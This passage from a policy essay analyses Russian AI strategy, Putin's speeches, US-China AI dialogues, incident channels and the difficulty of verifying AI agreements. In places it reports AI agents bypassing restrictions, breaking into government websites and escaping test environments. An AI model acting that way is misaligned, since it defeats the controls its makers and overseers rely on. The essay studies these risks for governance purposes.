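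Xu's remark resembles Amodei's point that researchers in 2023 had little to learn from weak models. But it would be dangerous if a whole industry followed it, because Chinese developers would start taking the danger seriously only when they had nearly caught up with the Americans. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader gives up the most safety when the race is close.

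## Russian strategy documents and statements

Russia is much further behind the leading American developers than China is, and no Russian model is among the world's best. Yet perhaps the most quoted sentence about the AI race comes from its president, Vladimir Putin. On 1 September 2017 he told students that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world" (Associated Press, *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence*, 2017). People often cite the sentence as proof that Russia wants to win the race.

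The occasion makes that reading doubtful. Putin was speaking in the Yaroslavl region at a televised lesson on the first day of the school year, which the organisers expected more than a million pupils to watch. His opening remarks, transcribed in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), are mostly advice on choosing a profession. He told the pupils that some countries had much more effective technology than Russia, and that Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty. He was encouraging teenagers to study science, and his remarks reveal little about what he had told his ministries to do.

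Putin's other remarks about AI get less attention. He spoke of "colossal opportunities and threats that are difficult to predict now", and said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly. According to Wang, in *Putin*, he promised that Russia would share its know-how with other nations, as it shares its nuclear technology. Russia would have given up little by keeping this promise, because it had little that the leaders in AI lacked. Like OpenAI's founders, Putin was worried about who would control AI. The remarks fail the first test because he didn't say what the threats were.

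Putin came closer to the safety dilemma in February 2024, in an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He said that nobody could stop AI research, just as nobody could have stopped gunpowder. But he recalled that the nuclear powers had begun to reach agreements once they felt that their weapons threatened humanity's existence. He expected states to agree on rules for AI too, when they realised that its uncontrolled development was a threat.

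Unlike the 2017 sentence, this statement treats the way states develop AI as a source of danger and joint restraint as the answer, without blaming any one country. It nearly passes the second test, although Putin did not say that competition makes development unbridled. The weakness is the timing, because the nuclear powers survived the crises they learned from, whereas states that wait for a loss of control in the strict sense may have no chance to negotiate afterwards. Putin also predicted an agreement rather than offering one, and did not say what Russia would accept in it.

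### The national strategy

Putin approved Russia's National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in October 2019. CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) has the full text in English. The strategy set goals up to 2030, and the decree introducing it gave "accelerated development" as the first purpose.

The strategy covers AGI, which it calls strong artificial intelligence, and lists work towards it among the techniques worth pursuing. It warns that creating AGI may have negative consequences, but attributes them to the "social and technological changes" that accompany AI, which could mean unemployment as easily as loss of control over machines. The strategy also acknowledges that neural networks are extremely hard to interpret, but presents this as a problem of trust, because people may reject results they do not understand.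 The American Action Plan similarly treated poor understanding mainly as an obstacle to using AI.

The strategy's compulsory principles include security and technological sovereignty. Security means that nobody may use AI to harm people deliberately and that officials should prevent and minimise AI's negative consequences. Technological sovereignty means being self-sufficient enough in AI, mainly by using Russian technology. The strategy does not specify which principle prevails if a Russian system is less safe than a foreign one.

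The strategy argues that a few leading companies are building barriers to keep others out of the market, and that Russia will lag behind economically and technologically if it develops AI inadequately. It considers only whether Russia catches up or falls behind, not the possibility that everyone develops AI too fast. The British railway memorandum of 1903 has the same gap in its account of competition. Because of this gap, the strategy fails the second test.

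Putin amended the strategy in February 2024, a week after the Carlson interview aired. TASS, the state news agency, reported about 40 pages of changes, including a passage that named restrictions imposed by "unfriendly countries" as a new challenge. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments had cut Russia off from advanced chips and many Western companies had left. DataGuidance's *Russia* reports that the amendments also added a definition of strong AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* lists human oversight and safety among the subjects they cover. The definition shows that officials thought strong AI was worth regulating or pursuing, but it doesn't show that they feared losing control of it.

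### New institutions and a new law

In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI. According to the decree, quoted in Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026), the commission is meant to improve policy on creating AI and introducing it into the economy, social services and public administration. Its stated purpose, like that of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, does not include keeping AI under control.

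In July, Russia's president signed a law on large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers build other products on. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the law applies to programs that perform many intellectual tasks at a human level and have at least a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This size threshold is very low. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could barely produce a page of text on one subject. The threshold alone does not separate models that might be dangerous from those that run on a laptop.

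The law also describes these models as working towards targets set by a human operator, so it has the same gap as the American statutory definition.

### The button

Putin's most consistently expressed fear about AI is that Russia will depend on foreigners for it. In November 2023 he warned against a Western monopoly (GZERO Media, *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*). Two years later he said that countries were competing to have their own language models. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reports that he considered Russian models vital to sovereignty because such models can influence the views of entire nations. He wanted Russia to rely solely on its own technology for state governance, security and law enforcement (TASS, *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions*, 2025).

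At the AI Journey conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026, Putin said Russia must not return to a situation in which "a 'button' is pressed on us and everything stops working", according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026) adds that he was referring to foreign partners who had left and abandoned a Russian enterprise. He thought it no less dangerous that foreign software might secretly work for its makers, or that a model trained on foreign values might pass them on to millions of users.

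Trump and China's TC260 both hope for a button that would stop a dangerous AI system, whereas Putin fears that someone abroad already has one. A shutdown mechanism under international supervision might reassure Washington and Beijing, but Moscow could see it as the foreign control it is trying to escape. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that Putin also insisted that Russia must set the safety, quality and behaviour requirements for its own models. This position allows for strict standards but leaves less room for foreign inspectors to check whether Russia meets them.

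Open-weight models solve only part of his problem. A Russian company that downloads a Chinese model can run it on its own computers, where the Chinese developer cannot switch it off. But the model still has whatever values or hidden faults it learned in training.

### "Cunning" agents

In the same speech, Putin came closest to naming loss of control. According to RIA Novosti, he said that AI had reached a qualitatively different level of autonomy. He called for limits on what AI agents may do without human oversight, and warned that they are becoming "increasingly intelligent and cunning" (TASS, *AI boundaries without human oversight must be clearly defined*) and are bypassing, or trying to bypass, some restrictions.

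Putin's remark passes a weak version of the first test. He was describing more than misuse, because an agent that evades its restrictions is acting against its makers' instructions. He may have had the attack on Hugging Face in mind. But he did not say that such an agent might escape permanently, and elsewhere in the speech he called AI a powerful instrument "in human hands" that people could use to create or to harm.

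His remedies were modest compared with his warning. He proposed limiting agents' authority and insuring against their mistakes. Insurance can compensate a customer whose agent buys the wrong goods, but no insurer could pay for an irreversible disaster. He also proposed ways for AI to enter into and carry out transactions, which would give agents more to do before anyone had shown that the limits worked.

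Putin also said that building AI into a company's operations can be irreversible, and that bans can no longer stop employees from using it. These remarks could have led him to a more cautious conclusion, because if companies can neither keep AI out nor remove it, there is a strong case for testing it thoroughly before it spreads. Putin instead wanted AI in every part of the economy and warned against "excessive bans", citing Russia's shortage of workers. A government with that problem has a reason to avoid delay even if no other country is racing.

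He also took back the sentence from 2017. He said the situation had changed radically, that having even the latest generation of AI no longer guarantees technological superiority, and that success now depends on how well a country reorganises its economy and government around the technology. He pointed out that the most advanced models cost more and more and may never earn the money back, so the banks financing them are taking a risk.

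If he believes this, he sees less to gain from coming first, and in RAND's formal model a smaller prize weakens the motive to accelerate. But a leader whose country cannot afford the largest data centres has an obvious reason to say they are not worth having. Either way, Russia would be staying out of the most expensive part of the race to save money, so its absence provides no evidence on the fourth test. He still wanted Russia at the forefront and ordered new nuclear power plants to supply AI with electricity.

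### The dilemma from behind the frontier

A country in Russia's position can do little to slow the AI race by pausing its own development. If OpenAI stops training for six months, the frontier may move more slowly, but American and Chinese companies will hardly notice if a Russian developer does the same. Yet Russia would suffer as much as anyone from an American or Chinese loss of control over AI.

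In the worked example from the formal models, the risk of catastrophe was 40% if the United States and China both raced and 5% if both went slowly. Suppose Russia finishes behind in any case and values every outcome without a catastrophe at 30. Its expected value is then 18 if the other two race and 28.5 if they go slowly. Suppose also that a Russian crash programme would add one percentage point to the risk, but would make Russia less dependent and so raise the value of a safe outcome to 31. With the programme, Russia's expected value is about 18.3 if the others race and 29.1 if they go slowly, so the programme leaves Russia slightly better off in either case.

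With these invented numbers, Russia gains almost nothing from its own restraint but more than 10 points from American and Chinese restraint. A Russian government that understood the safety dilemma might therefore continue its own programme while pressing the United States and China hard to slow down, since it would lose nothing by asking. Putin spoke less than three months after Amodei's call for a slower pace, but TASS's list of his key statements contains no such appeal. This suggests that loss of control ranks low among his concerns, though he may think that Washington would ignore him, or he may prefer to raise the matter privately.

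The formal models generally predict that the side that is behind will take more risks, though Stafford and colleagues' model predicts this only when that side is a bitter rival and still fairly capable. Russia is so far behind at the frontier of AI that it is barely a competitor there. It is a bitter and capable rival in the war in Ukraine, so its armed forces are a better place to look for the predicted risk-taking.

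### Weapons in Ukraine and at the United Nations

In 2017 Putin predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have "no other choice but to surrender". In Ukraine, only the first prediction has come true. Each side jams the radio links between the other's drones and their pilots, which gives both a reason to use software that can finish an attack without a link. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could find and select targets on its own. It reportedly relied on a processor from the American company Nvidia, an example of the dependence on foreign technology that Putin complains about.

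This looks like the risk-taking that the models predict, but the evidence does not show whether it comes from Russia's position in the AI race or from the pressure of war. Ukraine has also developed autonomous guidance. Its intelligence service has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The danger is also the lesser kind that Hegseth accepted, because a drone that picks the wrong target may kill civilians but does not copy itself to other computers or resist being switched off.

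Russia's defence ministry has published a concept for weapons that use AI, which Russian diplomats submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2023. It affirms that people remain responsible for such weapons. At the talks, Russia has argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep its weapons under human control. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution to continue work on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

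Russia's opposition to a binding ban on autonomous weapons fits the prediction that a country fighting a capable enemy will refuse limits. It is hard to reconcile with what Putin told Carlson about states coming to agree on rules for AI. But the United States, which is not behind, has also preferred voluntary commitments to a ban. Russia's position is therefore weak evidence about how it would respond to an offer of joint restraint on frontier models, where it has much less to lose.

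### One speaker, one stage

Most of the public evidence about Russian thinking on the dilemma comes from Putin, and much of that from one annual event, AI Journey. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models, organises the conference. The Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024) reports that the bank's chief executive, German Gref, accompanied Putin around an exhibition of its products that year. A speech to that audience will naturally favour Russian models and more investment, and state news agencies then choose which remarks to highlight. Kommersant, a newspaper the state does not own, reported many of the same points from the 2026 speech in *Путин выступил на конференции «Сбера» AI Journey*, which helps to confirm what Putin said but not what he believes.

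American politicians contradict one another in public, and China's cyberspace regulator and security minister describe different dangers. Such differences are harder to find in Russia, where criticism of national policy can be severely punished. The silence of Russian officials and developers about loss of control is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than the same silence would be in Washington. They may have discussed it privately, or they may never have had to, because Russia does not build the systems that would raise the question first.

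Putin has proposed extending the national strategy to 2036 and adding an action plan. Those documents will be better evidence than his speeches, because officials will have to carry them out. The remark about cunning agents would matter much more if either document turned it into a rule that could delay a Russian model.

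## What governments have said and agreed with one another

A strategy document commits only the government that issues it, but an agreement needs a rival's consent, so it shows which dangers both governments take seriously enough to discuss with an adversary. States seldom tell their enemies about their own failures, so two rivals that agree to do so probably each expect the other's accidents to harm them too. That expectation is part of the third test.

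The Soviet government acknowledged the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl only after Swedish workers had detected the fallout. Five months later the United States and the Soviet Union, though still enemies, both signed a convention that requires a state to report a nuclear accident promptly if radiation may cross a border, and to explain what happened, when and where. The convention did not require either country to close a reactor.

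Rivals can therefore share information about accidents without slowing their AI development. It matters whether each agreement on AI is binding, whether rivals can check compliance, and whether it limits how fast a country develops AI or only how the country uses it. None of the agreements in the table is known to limit the pace of development.

| Date | Agreement or statement | Binding? | What a rival can check | What it limits |
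|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | No | Whether the promised meetings and reports follow | Nothing |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons | No | Very little | Use |
| September 2026 | US-China dialogue on AI | No | Whether officials meet | Nothing |
| September 2026 | US-China channel for AI incidents | No published duty to report | Only incidents it learns of in other ways | Nothing |
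| November 2026 | "Guardrails", by Trump's account | No published text | Nothing until someone defines them | Unknown |
| November 2026 | Humans in military decisions, by Bessent's account | No published text | Very little | Use |
| November 2026 | Declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin | No | Whether talks on nuclear risks begin | Nothing on AI |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. It did not invite Russia. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration. The signatories warned of catastrophic harm from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control". They also called many of the risks inherently international, which partly acknowledges that an AI accident in one country could endanger others. But they did not say that competition among them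 made such an accident more likely, and they committed only to further research and talks.

Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, went further at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is the closest that any promise from these summits comes to limiting the pace of AI development. But each company sets its own thresholds, no government enforces them, and Anthropic, one of the sixteen, has since dropped a similar pledge from its own safety policy.

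Later hosts gave safety less prominence. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, but the Paris meeting in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the New Delhi meeting a year later was called the AI Impact Summit. China signed the final statement in Paris, while the United States and Britain refused. The statement was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, so their refusal is weak evidence of how either country sees loss of control.

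The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. A shared assessment could help in a trust dilemma, where each side needs to know that the other sees the danger too. About 30 countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, including China, Britain and the European Union, but the United States did not. American officials may have disagreed with the findings or disliked endorsing an international document. Either way, China cannot cite the report as evidence of what the American government believes. China's own support is also weaker than a signature on a treaty, because independent experts wrote the report and no government has to act on it.

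### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, and The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) cited it 18 months later as a precedent for talks with Trump.

The statement covers only one use of AI and does not limit how fast either country builds more capable systems. Neither government is known to have wanted to give a machine that decision, so they probably gave up little by agreeing. Neither can inspect the other's command system. A president could also keep the final decision and still start a war because of a false warning from an AI system. The statement is better evidence that the two governments can agree on anything about AI than that they understand the safety dilemma.

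### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed to begin talks between their governments on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement on 19 May and said the talks were meant to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

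The United States and China added more detail in Washington in September. According to the White House fact sheet, summarised in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a communication channel for incidents. Treasury Secretary Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

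The two official accounts also differ on what to call the technology. According to the White House, both sides agreed on "super intelligence". China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said only that Beijing valued Washington's use of its term. The difference matters for an incident channel, because an official who has to report a "super intelligence incident" needs to know whether the term covers a faulty chatbot.

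The accounts also emphasise different dangers. According to China's readout of the September talks, summarised in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent "misuse and abuse", which describes people doing harm with AI. But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi also urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs.

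Berkowitz points out that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. Two months later this was still unsettled. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other, which is less than the White House had announced in September. In *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Brazil's Veja expected them to settle the details within days. The Straits Times' account does not mention any session of the dialogue due by November.

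One purpose of such a channel could be to prevent a mistake about intentions. Veja reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government website as well as American ones. If agents from an American laboratory entered a Chinese ministry's network during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the United States, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. This problem is closer to the security dilemma than to the safety dilemma, and a government could want a channel solely to address it, without believing that anyone might permanently lose control of AI.

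The other purpose is to learn from failures before they become disasters. This would require governments to report near misses, such as an agent that escaped its test environment but harmed nobody, and to explain which safeguard failed. An agreement to do this would be much better evidence for the third test, because each side would be treating the other's laboratories as a source of danger to itself. The agreement would also be harder to reach, because a report on a near miss reveals what a model can do and how to get around its safeguards. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning that a race is close can even make both sides take more risks.

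A government can also report only what it knows. Employees of the company concerned are usually the first to notice an escape, and the company may not yet understand what happened or may not want to admit it. The channel will therefore be no faster than companies' reports to their own governments.

### Xi and Trump in Shenzhen

The leaders met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through overseas data centres. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Making history’*, Trump acknowledged that this might "insult" Xi; Beijing threatened countermeasures. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that seeking limited cooperation while cutting off China's AI supplies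 "doesn't set up the conditions for productive dialogue".

The day before the meeting, Xi had called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI and praised the many large models that Chinese companies had produced (Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). He was more specific about the danger when he met Trump. According to the official Chinese account in the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he said that both countries should strengthen coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

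Xi called this a task for both countries, which treated loss of control as a shared problem, though in very general terms. He did not propose a pause, an inspection or any limit, or suggest that the rivalry itself was making control harder. The Straits Times points out that the Chinese account also left out the dispute over chips. The omission was tactful, but the race and the safety talks conflict over chips.

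Some Chinese academics make the argument more fully. A text from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that "no country can remain immune" from AI's risks, so preventing them may be a common interest despite geopolitical rivalry. This is the reasoning behind the third test, but the text is not a Chinese government statement.

Trump, by contrast, said publicly at APEC that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

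Trump had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax in September, so asking people to be careful is a step away from that position. But he did not say what the bad elements were, and he could have meant criminals with powerful tools as easily as AI systems that escape control. If he meant literally that he rejects anything that would "control or stifle" AI, that would rule out a joint limit on the pace of development, even one with reliable inspections. He may have meant only rules from international organisations, which would leave room for a deal with Xi.

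Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" and adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. This report is weak evidence of an agreement, because BigGo is a news aggregator and the phrase appears in neither the Chinese account nor Trump's remark as Reuters reported it. Even if the phrase is accurate, it doesn't show that the two leaders agreed on any particular guardrail.

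On 20 November the United States had not yet published an official account of the meeting between Xi and Trump, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, so readers could not compare the two sides' accounts. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes a promise of an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". If the plan covers AI, it will be more informative than either leader's remarks.

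### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview.

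A rule for all military decisions would cover a drone that picks its own target after losing its radio link, while a rule for major actions might cover only the order to begin an offensive. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

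Both versions cover more than the 2024 statement, which was limited to nuclear weapons, but the evidence for them is weaker. Both governments published the 2024 commitment, but this time it appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* gives a reason for caution, reporting that after the May summit the White House claimed agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's account, it shows what the American side says it wanted or heard, not necessarily what Xi accepted.

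Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He was willing to limit how armies use AI but treated faster development as a source of safety, so on this evidence he fails the second test.

He may also be wrong that the two subjects are separate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. If both armies compete on speed, each officer who stops to check a machine's advice slows his side down. Liao fears that without clear limits, commanders will come to rely on the machine's recommendations under wartime pressure. A human would still be involved, as Bessent requires, but might do little more than approve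 those recommendations. In 2018, Danzig raised the same doubt about humans "in the loop".

### The declaration with Putin

Trump, Xi and Putin also held their first three-way meeting on 19 November. Their declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full, has four points. They promised to reform the United Nations and increase supplies of refined petroleum products, and they objected to abuses of jurisdiction by the International Criminal Court. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on nuclear risks.

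The declaration does not mention AI. The three leaders may still have discussed it, since the text also leaves out the wars in Ukraine and Iran. But the omission means that Russia has joined neither the American-Chinese talks on AI nor any three-way commitment about it. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times.

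The declaration's paragraph on nuclear weapons suggests how hard it would be to reach an agreement on the pace of AI. The declaration sets no date even for talks. Trump has wanted a treaty with Russia and China to reduce nuclear arms since his first term, but China has consistently refused because its arsenal is much smaller than those of Russia and the United States. A country that is behind in AI has the same reason to reject a limit that would preserve the gap.

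### Why checking is so difficult

How hard it is to check compliance depends on what an agreement limits.

Rules on military use are among the hardest to check. Satellite images cannot show whether an officer approved a strike, and an army can change its software in minutes. Even an inspector beside the officer could not tell whether the officer had weighed the machine's advice or just followed it. Compliance with an agreement to report incidents is a little easier to check, because a government that hides an accident may be caught if the effects reach other countries or an employee talks. But an absence of reports would not show whether there had been no accidents or only unreported ones.

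Enormous data centres make the pace of development easier to observe in one respect, and Katzke and Futerman base their hopes for verification on them. From outside, however, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records from the computers or access to the staff, and either could expose commercial and military secrets. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that a company can tolerate such access from an organisation it has chosen, but accepting inspectors whom a foreign government trusts would be much harder.

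When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, foreign operators can observe part of its work. By barring this, the November chip rules may move that work to Chinese data centres that outsiders know less about. But a country with fewer advanced chips also has less capacity for a large secret project, so its rivals have less reason to fear one.

Inspectors would not have to catch every violation to deter cheating. In the worked example of a prisoner's dilemma, each state received a payoff of 57 if both went slowly, 39 if both raced, and 80 if it raced alone. If a state secretly breaks an agreement to go slowly, and early detection would make its rival race too, cheating benefits it only if the chance of early detection is below about 56%. But detection has to come before the cheat's lead becomes decisive, so an annual inspection could be far too late.

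It may therefore make sense for the two governments to start with agreements that require less proof. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two sides may choose something relatively easy first, which can also build trust. He was comparing farm trade with AI and chips, but the same could apply within AI. If one government promptly reported an embarrassing incident and the other did not exploit it, each would learn something about how the other behaves under an agreement.

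### The G20 summit in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit of major economies. The summit is scheduled for 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort owned by Trump's family (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). On 2 December Trump said Russia would attend but that he did not know whether Putin would come himself (Gândul, *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami*, 2026).

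The official agenda does not favour limits on AI. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists innovation in AI and advanced manufacturing as one of three main themes, alongside deregulation and abundant energy. Progress is more likely at the meeting between Trump and Xi, although they also have to deal with tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key measure of success is whether the leaders' agreements become working arrangements. For AI, that could mean a date for the dialogue, a written list of incidents that each side must report, or a Chinese statement confirming Bessent's account. Any of these would make the existing promises easier to check. To address the safety dilemma itself, the two governments would have to discuss how fast they are building AI systems.
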